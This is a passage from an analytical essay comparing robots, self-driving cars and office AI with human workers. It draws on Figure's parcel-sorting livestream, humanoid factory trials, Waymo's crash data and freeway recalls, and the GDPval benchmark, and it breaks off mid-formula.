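The other model works from a video of a person and attempts much longer tasks, lasting up to ten minutes. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* shows it potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making filter coffee and assembling a kit, none of which it had trained on. The robot started potting the plant eleven minutes after an employee began recording the single demonstration. In another run, the video showed a watering can but the robot had only a cup of water, so it used the cup.

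Skild AI also measured how much the video helps. It trained two versions of a model on the same 100,000 hours of data, one that took its instructions as video and one that took them as text. On unfamiliar tasks, the video version succeeded at 66% of steps and the text version at 9%. The company estimates that the text version would need about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match the video version. The text version reached 86% with 2,000 demonstrations, so extensive training on one task still gives better results than one video.

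The 66% success rate is per step, and people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt every step. If steps were independent and nobody helped, a robot with that rate would complete a ten-step task 1.6% of the time. The ten-minute tasks involve dozens of steps, so the robot must have done better than this in the videos, either because it retried failed steps or because those tasks suited it.

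Learning from one example could greatly reduce the work of teaching a robot the many tasks in a job, but the robot would still have to become much more reliable at each one. Holson's second list would be a good test of these models because neither company chose the tasks. Skild AI says its demonstrations can come from a different scene and viewpoint, so the films of Holson in his silver suit might serve as the prompts.

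## Humanoid robots measured against human workers

Physical Intelligence's robots took several times as long as a person on tasks with socks and sandwiches, but humanoid robots can now handle parcels about as fast as people. In May 2026, Figure's robots put parcels on a conveyor belt for 200 hours, and an intern who raced them for ten hours won by only 1.5%. However, the totals don't account for mistakes, and loading a belt is only part of a parcel sorter's job. In paid work, robots have mostly been slower than people, although they have been faster in a few recent factory trials.

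### Two hundred hours of parcels

The task was to take boxes and padded envelopes from a pile, find the barcode on each one, and put the package on the belt with the barcode facing down, ready for a scanner. Ars Technica's *The Internet can't stop watching Figure AI's humanoid robots handling packages* reports that Figure began the broadcast on 13 May and planned to stop after eight hours. An earlier Figure demo had lasted one hour, and Adcock warned viewers of "high odds something breaks". Eight hours passed without a breakdown, so the company kept going.

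The robots handled nearly 250,000 parcels in 200 hours, or 1,248 an hour, according to 凤凰网's *深圳自变量机器人，把美国机器人一哥踢进斩杀线！145%效率，成本只有三成* (2026). TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports just over 28,000 in the first 24 hours, or about 1,170 an hour, so the robots seem to have sped up slightly after the first day.

One robot worked at a time while two others waited on chargers. Adcock said in an interview that a battery lasts about four hours, after which the robot calls for a replacement and walks off to charge (The Star, *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run*, 2026). *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)* (2026), by the hobby roboticist Alan Timm, records one-hour shifts on the first day. Timm guessed that the robots also needed to cool down. He could find no explanation for why a robot called Rose replaced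 one called Frank on the second day. The 200-hour run therefore shows that a team of robots with spares can keep a belt supplied, but it does not show that one robot can work for eight days.

### The intern's ten hours

On 17 May Aimé Gérard, an intern at Figure, did the same task for ten hours, with the meal and rest breaks that California law requires. BeInCrypto's *Human Intern Beats Figure AI’s Humanoid Robot in 10-Hour Contest* reports totals of 12,924 parcels for Gérard and 12,732 for the robots. The robots took the lead around the fifth hour, when he went to the bathroom, but he later regained it, according to ProPakistani (2026).

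Adcock's final scores, which ForkLog (2026) reproduces, average 2.79 seconds per parcel for Gérard and 2.83 for the robots. Each average is the full ten hours divided by the parcel total, so Gérard's includes his breaks. If his breaks totaled an hour, he took about 2.5 seconds per parcel while working, about 13% faster than the robots, which made up most of the difference by not stopping.

Adcock said this was "the last time a human will ever win". He may be right about this task, but the contest is weak evidence of how robots compare with trained workers. Gérard was one person, and sorting parcels was not his usual job, so an experienced sorter might have been faster. He also had a large audience and finished with blisters and a forearm that he said felt broken, so he might have been much slower the next morning.

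### What counted as a failure

Adcock reported "zero failures" after the first 30,000 parcels, counting a failure only when the robots stopped doing the task, not when they put a parcel down incorrectly. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that the roboticist Ayanna Howard told Business Insider she saw parcels with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that the robot knocked off the belt. Timm thought the robots were almost perfect with soft parcels, but saw many boxes whose labels faced sideways.

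Figure's scores did not include error counts, but Adcock said the company's goal was a 90% success rate at turning parcels for scanning. The actual rate was presumably lower, since companies don't usually set goals they have already reached. Even at 90%, the robots would have put down about 125 parcels an hour incorrectly.

Errors could change the result considerably. If the robots placed 90% of their parcels correctly and Gérard placed 99% of his, he would have won by 1,336 correct parcels instead of 192. Nobody published either error rate, so the real margin is unknown.

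The parcels were also easier to handle than those in a warehouse would be. An investor told Business Insider that the conveyor was a large loop that kept bringing back the same parcels. He described the broadcast as a test of reliability, not of how much a busy warehouse could process. The robots never had to deal with thousands of new shapes and labels, and a parcel they put down badly came round again.

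Many viewers instead argued about whether the robots were working without human control. One robot seemed to touch its head, and some people took this as a sign that a remote operator was adjusting a virtual-reality headset. Adcock denied any teleoperation and said viewers could see that the robot lifts its left hand out of the way every time it turns left to fetch parcels. A movement that recurs at the same point in the task fits a learned habit better than it fits an operator adjusting a headset.

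TechRadar's writer also doubted the headset theory, adding that Figure had no reason to lie. Figure did have a reason, since it needs customers and investors, but that motive doesn't make the theory any more likely. Adcock says the software runs entirely on the robot. An outside engineer could have tested this by blocking the robot's radio links for an hour while it worked.

According to Adcock, people did not intervene during the run. When a robot got stuck, its software triggered a reset, and a robot with a fault could leave for maintenance by itself. An employer would still want to know how often robots reset or left for maintenance, and how long the repairs took.

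### Two arms and plain grippers

On 12 August the Chinese company X Square Robot set out to beat Figure's average of 1,248 parcels an hour. Its system has two arms with ordinary grippers and no legs. 陈 (2026) reports in *大小形状全随机！机器人挑战1小时分拣1248件，最终干了1816件！* that it handled 1,816 parcels of random shapes and sizes in a live one-hour broadcast. 凤凰网 gives a success rate of over 98% and says the grippers handled soft bags of clothing by spreading them flat and then lining up the label.

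This is 45% faster than Figure's robots, apparently with fewer errors, although an hour is too short to learn much about overheating or wear. A 98% success rate still means up to about 36 failures an hour. X Square estimates that its system costs about 30% as much as its American rivals' systems, but it has to guess what theirs cost. The result shows that this task doesn't require legs or five-fingered hands.

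Specialised machines are faster still. In May, Plus One Robotics broadcast eight hours of work by a non-humanoid parcel system. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that the system made 19,784 picks, at an average of 1.45 seconds each. A pick may involve less work than Figure's task, because some sorting lines can read a label whichever way it faces.

### How fast is a human sorter?

Published figures for human workers conflict. The 凤凰网 article says a skilled worker handles about 900 parcels an hour. Plus One Robotics' *Pennsylvania Facility Turns its Sorter into a 24/7 Revenue Engine* says that feeding parcels into a machine by hand "tops out" at around 2,250 an hour. The company sells machines that replace this work, so it has no reason to exaggerate workers' speed, but its figure is a maximum, not an average.

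The soundest figures come from US Postal Service auditors. USPS OIG (2020) describes a sorting machine with five stations where employees feed in packages. The target is 4,500 packages an hour, or 900 per station with all five in use. An earlier audit, USPS OIG's *Small Package Sorting System Performance* (2017), found that the 33 machines then in service beat their throughput target by about 5% on average. If the target was the same then, each station handled about 945 packages an hour.

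| Who did the work | Length of the run | Parcels per hour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal workers, per feeding station | Normal operation | About 900 to 945 | Not given |
| Gérard | 10 hours | 1,292 | Not given |
| Figure's robots, contest | 10 hours | 1,273 | Not given; goal of 90% |
| Figure's robots, whole broadcast | 200 hours | 1,248 | Not given; goal of 90% |
| X Square's two arms | 1 hour | 1,816 | Over 98% |
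| Plus One's system | 8 hours | 2,488 | Not given |

The postal figure includes ordinary delays, such as waiting for the next container, so it is a good estimate of what an employer gets from a worker. Gérard showed that a person can go faster. Figure's robots beat the ordinary pace by about a third before any deduction for errors, but they didn't beat a person who was trying hard.

According to the same audit, the Postal Service also expected its machines to process 385 packages per hour of employee time. At 4,500 packages an hour, that implies about 12 people per machine, only five of whom feed it. The others presumably bring parcels, empty the machine's 196 bins and clear jams. Even a robot that fed parcels perfectly would therefore do less than half of the work around the machine.

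### Robots in paid work

Figure's longest-running customer is BMW, which began using Figure's robots at a car factory in South Carolina. In February 2025, Adcock said a "fleet" of them was performing "end-to-end operations" there. When Fortune (2025) asked BMW, a spokesperson described a single robot. Until March, it had only practised picking up and placing parts outside production hours. It then began doing the same task during live production.

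The deployment later became more substantial. Sacra reports that Figure 02, an older model, worked ten-hour shifts over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running time, or about one part every 50 seconds. Ten hours every weekday for 11 months would total about 2,400 hours, so the robot ran for only about half that time. Figure redesigned the forearm and wrist electronics in its next model because they had been unreliable.

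BMW has since tried Figure's robots on another task, moving components from containers into trolleys. In August 2026 BMW's head of logistics, Ulrich Wieland, said "they're still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. He added that development was moving quickly.

Agility Robotics has had humanoids at work for longer than Figure. When asked about Figure's broadcast, Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." Its customers include Amazon, the car-parts maker Schaeffler and the warehouse operator GXO. But Understanding AI reports that Agility still keeps its working robots inside safety enclosures, away from people. The company plans to use them outside the enclosures once they can slow down or stop when someone comes close.

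Long use exposed a fault in Agility's robots that a short demo would not have revealed. Several robots that had been in service for a while began to fall over when they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up again. Engineers found that a circuit board in the leg was gradually bending. After thousands of steps, crouching pulled a cable loose, and straightening the leg pushed it back in.

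Heat limits some robots much sooner. When researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a remote-control system for humanoids in 2025, their robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes. A year or two ago, Unitree's G1 could carry a small box for about five minutes and then had to stop for 30 to 60, so it worked at most 14% of the time. The improved G1 stops for ten minutes at a time and can work for a third to 60% of a shift. Figure's robots evidently do better, though lifting small parcels beside a belt is fairly light work.

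A robot from the Chinese company Galbot takes boxes off a shelf in a pharmaceutical warehouse and drops them into a chute for delivery workers. A reporter from Understanding AI watched it in May 2026 and found that it took around 40 seconds per box, or about 90 boxes an hour. Galbot says its newer installations are twice as fast. The company also has to train the robot on each new product, which it says takes five minutes. That would be a small burden for a warehouse that adds a few products a week but a large one for a shop whose stock changes daily.

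Factory trials in China have produced better results. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes G2, a robot that works on several kinds of production line. Its maker says it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at one electronics manufacturer. If the tasks were independent, the robot's failure rate under those conditions was probably below about 0.13%, which is good enough for much factory work.

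On another line, G2 cut threads into holes in seat-belt parts in "as little as" 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for the worker who previously did the job. This is one of the few cases in which a robot beat a person at a paid task. However, the comparison is between the robot's best time and the worker's usual one, and the task is relatively easy for a learned policy because the part always arrives in the same position.

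Cloth is harder to handle. Aitu, which makes sewing technology, is testing robots in clothing factories. They succeed in separating pieces of fabric 97% of the time, but that figure is for one kind of product and one kind of fabric. Aitu estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, says humanoids do individual processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people.

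The robot maker AgiBot tried something closer to a whole job by putting six robots to work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience shop, with tasks that included making coffee, filling shelves and greeting customers. Imperatrice (2026), in *Des robots humanoïdes passent une « période d’essai » en supérette*, reports that two failed the company's assessment. One did too little about restocking the shelves, and the other left the shop after finding a full rubbish bin. The trial was partly a publicity stunt, but the failures are interesting because neither robot failed by dropping something. A parcel contest doesn't test whether a robot can notice that a shelf needs filling or knows what to do when the bin is full, and a shop assistant has to do both.

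### How a demo can mislead

The difference between BMW's single robot and Adcock's "fleet" was in the wording. Videos can mislead even when everything they show really happened.

The simplest way for a robot demo to mislead is to show only the best attempt. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a viewer may be watching the one success in 100 tries. The company need not be dishonest, since people naturally post the run that worked.

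Companies can also arrange the scene so that the difficult parts of a task never come up. They might use a stiff towel, leave the cupboard door open, or film in the room where they trained the robot. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence gives the example of pouring wine. A robot that can pour one bottle into one glass may not manage any other bottle, glass or room, and a single demo can't show whether it would.

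Editing can hide how slowly a robot works and how much human help it gets. A cut between two shots may conceal a person putting a dropped object back, and Newman points to one impressive video with a suspicious number of cuts. When footage is played at four times normal speed, a robot that needs 12 seconds per parcel appears to need only three, which is roughly how long Figure's robots really took.

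Hidden teleoperation is the most serious problem for anyone trying to judge AI from robot demonstrations, because a person is supplying the skill. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at an event where Elon Musk told guests that "Optimus is not a canned video". The robots were physically present, but Understanding AI considers it pretty clear that people were controlling them remotely. The guests learned that the hardware could serve a drink, but almost nothing about the AI meant to control it. Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advises people to doubt that a robot is autonomous unless its makers explicitly say so.

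A humanoid shape makes people more likely to overestimate a robot's abilities. Hurst says people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer can, but would not assume the same of a robot arm. He accuses many start-ups of exploiting this assumption to raise money, though his own company also sells humanoids.

A long, uncut broadcast such as Figure's leaves little room for selecting or editing footage, but it does not rule out staging or remote control. The looped conveyor was a kind of staging. Levine would rather see large-scale tests in real workplaces, with numerical results.

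### Conditions for a fair comparison

A network would match a trained worker if it did the worker's job as well, for as long, with no more help. To find out, a test would have to meet several conditions that most of these contests and deployments did not:

- **An experienced worker.** The comparison should be with several people who do the job for a living, working at a pace they can keep up all week.
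- **The same inputs and quality standard.** Both sides should get the same mix of new parcels, and only correctly placed ones should count. The testers should count the people's mistakes too.
- **Full shifts.** The clock should keep running through breaks, charging, cooling and repairs. Several weeks would be better than one day, since Agility's leg fault took thousands of steps to appear.
- **Counted interventions.** Someone should record every minute that people spend helping, whether they free a stuck parcel, restart a robot or control it from another building.
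- **Exceptions.** The test should include torn bags, missing labels, leaking boxes and parcels that are stuck together, as often as they occur at a real site.
- **The whole job.** Placing parcels is the most regular part of sorting. The robot should also have to fetch more parcels, clear a jam and tell someone when a machine sounds wrong, if the worker does.
- **An outside observer.** Somebody with no stake in the result should choose the inputs, check for remote control and publish all the runs, including the bad ones.

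Figure's contest did well on only one of these conditions, the length of the shift. It may also have given both sides the same parcels, but it had no published error count. The G2 trial covered a full shift and counted errors, but the robot's maker reported the result, and the robot did one task at one station. The conditions are reasonable, since postal auditors already measure sorting machines in ordinary use and publish their findings, including how much human labour the machines need.

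### Is one task enough?

An employer might reply that none of this matters, because a warehouse only needs a cheaper way to get parcels onto a belt. The robot doesn't have to do everything a sorter does, since the remaining workers can handle the exceptions.

This reply is largely correct, and a simple calculation shows when it works. Suppose a worker needs h seconds per parcel. A robot fails on a fraction f of parcels, and a person spends t seconds putting each failure right. Human labour per parcel then falls from h to f × t, so the robot saves labour whenever

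f × t < h.

At the postal pace of 900 parcels an hour, a worker spends 4 seconds on each one. If each failure takes 30 seconds to fix, a robot with a 2% failure rate needs 0.6 seconds of human time per parcel, a saving of 85%. A robot with a 10% failure rate needs 3 seconds, a saving of only 25%, and if each failure takes a minute to fix, it creates more work than it removes. The time needed to deal with failures also depends on the site. On a sorting line that automatically sends unread parcels round again, most failures would take little human time.

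Robots can also make up for low speed with long hours. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one belt station around the clock takes just over four full-time employees working 40 hours each. Figure needed about three robots for continuous work. At equal speed and accuracy, those three robots would do the work of those employees, not counting repairs.

The clearest commercial success is Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a robot that unloads boxes from trailers and containers and looks nothing like a person. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the fleet handles about 800,000 boxes a week. Companies keep using Stretch even though it would fail almost every condition for matching a warehouse worker.

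The success of simpler machines also weakens the business case for humanoids. Ben Armstrong of MIT says humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive tasks more cheaply. According to Understanding AI, conventional machines already do most of the tasks that would be worth a great deal of robot training. Humanoid companies therefore look for work that varies too much for those machines, but not too much for current AI. Sorting returned clothes may be such work. Popa (2026), in *Sereact’s two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe*, quotes the head of the robotics company Sereact calling returns "the hardest manipulation problem in fashion logistics".

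The reply is weaker as an argument that AI can be trained to do most jobs. Employers could in principle automate a job one task at a time, with a different machine for each, but somebody would have to set up every machine. The purchase price of a robot has historically been well under half the total cost of putting it to work. Suppose setting up a new task takes 100 hours of skilled labour, and the robot then saves 85% of the human time. On full-time parcel work, the robot would save 100 hours in about three weeks. On a task that takes a worker one hour a week, it would need more than two years, and many jobs consist largely of such tasks.

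Cheaper set-up would change this, so robots that learn from one example or work in unfamiliar places matter a great deal commercially. For now, buyers are cautious. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that GXO agreed with the robot maker Apptronik in November 2026 to put up to 1,000 humanoids into GXO's warehouses over four years, but only if the trials succeed.

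## Self-driving cars from demo to service

Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers every day, while the humanoids that GXO ordered still have to pass their trials. In September 2026, people in California took about 357,000 rides a week in driverless cars from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo has taken learned systems further into a physical job than any humanoid company has, but it took eleven years to go from its first experiments to a public service. In November 2026 it also had to take its cars off US freeways because they kept driving into closed lanes.

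### The forecasts of 2015 and 2016

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, said his eldest son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't. The next year Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years and that owning a car would "go the way of the DVD" by 2025. Understanding AI points out that a decade after these forecasts, people still couldn't buy a fully self-driving car.

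Urmson's prediction came closest. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, dates Waymo's first public driverless service to 2020, in Phoenix. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. His prediction was off by about a year for Phoenix and by much more for everywhere else. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

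Narayanan uses the same history in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* to argue that even breakthrough technologies spread slowly, noting that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. But slow adoption explains only part of the delay. The early cars could not safely carry passengers without a human driver, so much of that time was spent making them reliable, and the freeway trouble suggests that this work isn't finished.

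### The service in late 2026

Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Alphabet's chief executive said in October that Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles autonomously (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). It isn't clear that the service is cheaper than paying drivers. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. In California, Waymo drove 47.9% of its miles that quarter without a rider.

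Its rivals are harder to judge. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. By October 2026 its service area in Houston covered roughly 250 square miles, about as much as Waymo was adding across five cities in a week, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. In China, Baidu said that its Apollo Go service had passed 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025. These figures don't show how often the cars crash. US companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless miles, so outsiders couldn't work out the other companies' crash rates.

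### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The first three rows of the table follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars |
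|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury when vehicles collided at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Injury when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault. This probably explains why the improvement is smallest for collisions from behind, which careful driving can do little to prevent.

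The human figures come from police reports and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where the company's cars drive most. For injuries of any severity, they also adjust for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. They make no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

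The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside group, found a smaller but still large difference. It reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Deciding which crashes people would have reported takes judgement. IIHS also thinks the federal reporting system is too poor to monitor a much larger fleet.

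An employer judging whether AI can do a driver's job should compare Waymo with sober professionals rather than the average motorist, because that average includes drunk and exhausted people. Waymo says there are no public data for calculating the crash rates of taxi and ride-hailing drivers. But even if professionals had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, they would have had about 29 over the distance in which Waymo had three.

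### Once in a million miles

Suppose a dangerous situation, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, arises once in a million miles. The chance of not meeting it in n miles is about e^(−n/1,000,000). A demo of 1,000 miles will miss it 99.9% of the time, and a company would have to drive three million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone who drives 12,500 miles a year would meet it about once in 80 years, yet we expect people to cope with such things the first time. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, so its fleet there would meet such a situation about every three days on average.

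There are also many kinds of rare event. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each arising once in ten million miles on average, and engineers fix each one for good after a car first meets it. At first, a car meets a new kind about every 10,000 miles. After ten million miles, the engineers will have fixed about 63% of the kinds, but a car will still meet a new one about every 27,000 miles, which is less than three times as rare as at the start. This is roughly why a car that drives itself well most of the time can still be many years from working without a driver.

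It takes even more driving to show that serious crashes are rare. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. By the same arithmetic as in the robot trials, a company would need about 14 million miles without one to be fairly confident that its cars do better. Deaths are rarer still, and Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the same test for fatal crashes would take 275 million miles without one. 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

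Waymo has now driven about that far, and its comparison with human drivers combines deaths and serious injuries, which gives it more crashes to count. Three crashes is still a small number, but even allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 85% and 99% below the human one. Results for single cities are much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes over 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would average only about two over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time.

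### Roadworks

Crash rates also leave out mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction zones, which they were passing through more than 10,000 times a day. In Phoenix, cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo's July recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), says the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

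Waymo resumed freeway rides at the end of July, but the problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. A car also drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 17 November, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state had banned Waymo from its freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide (AFP, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). It recalled all 4,488 of its cars before it had a final fix.

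None of the eleven incidents caused a collision. If the cars were still passing 10,000 construction zones a day, they passed about 400,000 in those 40 days and failed in about one in 36,000. But most of those zones were probably on ordinary streets. If one in a hundred was on a freeway, the failure rate there was about one in 360, which is too high where people are working in the road.

Every car runs the same software, so they all share its faults, whereas a human driver who misreads a barrier doesn't cause other drivers to misread it. A correction also reaches every car. The second November recall concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer signalled, and Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed this with new software before it filed the notice. Other surprises have included school buses and a San Francisco blackout that put out the traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo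 Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

### Choosing where to drive

Engineers avoid some rare events by limiting a system's operating domain, the places and conditions in which it may work unaided. SAE International, an engineering body, ranks automated driving by how much a person still has to do. Systems the public can easily buy, such as Ford's BlueCruise, are Level 2, which means a driver has to watch the road all the time. Waymo's cars are Level 4 and need no driver within their operating domain. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere in any conditions, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says none exists.

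The November recall removed freeways from the domain. The crash record is also limited to surface streets in cities with little snow, so it is good evidence about the places where Waymo drives but much weaker evidence about mountain roads in winter.

Waymo enlarges the domain in stages. In Germany, it planned to begin by mapping a city's streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In Dallas, it admitted riders from a waiting list in February 2026 and everyone else in August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). By then it had carried nearly 150,000 people there, but it still had to test the cars on the city's freeways before offering freeway rides.

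Simulation reduces the local work. Engineers can replay a recorded drive with new software, or change the scene so that a cyclist swerves. In February 2026 Waymo described a simulator that can produce events as unlikely as a tornado. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Learned driving models help too, because a network trained in several cities has already learned how a bus pulls out. But copying good drivers is not enough. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Waymo's researchers found that a network trained on 30 million examples of human driving still couldn't handle complex situations. They improved it by adding artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course, much as the MolmoBot team later did with robot arms.

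Waymo now opens service in new cities much faster than it did in the first four. It served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 15 cities by August. These dates don't show how much of the time still needed to open a city goes to training and testing, and how much to permits, depots and chargers. A successful launch also doesn't mean that the cars have encountered every situation the city can present. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the fleet spreads, it keeps running into situations it isn't prepared to handle.

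### Help from a distance

When a situation is unclear, a car can request help from a person in a remote centre. Waymo says these staff answer questions and suggest routes while the software keeps controlling the car, so this isn't teleoperation.

Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about one every ten hours of driving. If each stop takes a minute of a person's time, people are helping for 0.16% of the driving time, and if each takes five minutes, 0.8%. Either way, one person could look after many cars, so the cars are automated in a way that a remotely controlled housekeeping robot is not. But the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the cars weren't becoming more independent. A company also has to employ enough people for events such as a blackout, when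 hundreds of cars may need help at once.

### Are robots where cars were in 2015?

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, quoted by Understanding AI, write that learning for robotic manipulation now "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". If they are right, useful general robots could be a decade or more away, and would arrive in a few places first.

Robots have some advantages over self-driving cars. Most of their mistakes do little harm. A household might tolerate a robot that breaks a cup every month, and a robot that folds towels needs far less testing before use than the 275 million miles required for a car. Robots can also practise indoors, day and night, away from the public. A company can sell a robot that does only part of the housework, whereas a car that handles only part of a journey still needs a driver.

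A home robot can still make dangerous mistakes, such as falling on a child or leaving a pan on a lit stove. 1X has told families with young children that they can't join its home tests later this year. This restricts where its humanoid can operate, much as an operating domain does for a self-driving car.

In other ways, driving is much easier than housework. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake while avoiding contact with anything, whereas a household robot has to handle objects. Roads have lanes, signs and laws that make other people's behaviour fairly predictable. People were also already driving every day, so a company could collect examples by putting sensors on their cars. Assuming an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's cars drove for about 1.7 million hours in California in one quarter, over three times the length of the largest collection of robot recordings mentioned earlier.

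Mapping is also more worthwhile for cars. Once Waymo has mapped a street, thousands of passengers can benefit, whereas a week spent preparing a robot for one house would help only one household. Home robots therefore need to generalise to new places sooner than taxis did, and the results from unfamiliar homes suggest that this may be easier than becoming reliable. They are much further behind on reliability, which is what took the cars so long. On balance, the comparison is a reason to expect slow progress in work where mistakes are dangerous, but a much weaker reason to expect it in tasks such as sorting laundry.

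### The rest of a driver's work

A taxi driver also lifts suitcases, helps frail passengers to the door, cleans up when someone is sick and notices strange engine noises. Waymo's software does none of this. Passengers load their own bags, depot staff clean and repair the cars, and remote workers help with confusing situations. In early 2026, Waymo paid DoorDash couriers to shut car doors that passengers in Atlanta had left open.

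This arrangement works because driving fills most of a taxi driver's day, and the other tasks can be done at the depot or by the customer. Many other driving jobs involve more work outside the vehicle. A parcel courier gets out at every stop, and a removal worker spends much of the day carrying furniture. Even if the van drives itself, someone still has to travel in it to carry the sofa upstairs, so the employer saves hardly any labour until a robot can do the carrying too.

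## Office work compared with professionals

Office work such as preparing a tax return can be done entirely on a computer, so it shows what besides the lack of a body keeps AI from doing whole jobs. Two well-known tests give very different results. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of the tasks in one test, but did acceptable work on only 6% of the projects in the other.

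### GDPval: set tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from well-paid digital work. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the occupations in each that earn the most in total, provided at least 60% of an occupation's tasks were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take about seven hours each on average to complete. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet and look up the relevant health standards.

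For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the AI and a professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of tasks.

GPT-5 managed about 39%. Other experts then reviewed the work that had lost and most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 3% of it (roughly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced) catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. Nobody checked the professionals' work in the same way, so it isn't clear how much worse than people this is.

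Someone also has to check what the AI produces. Suppose a worker lets the AI try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

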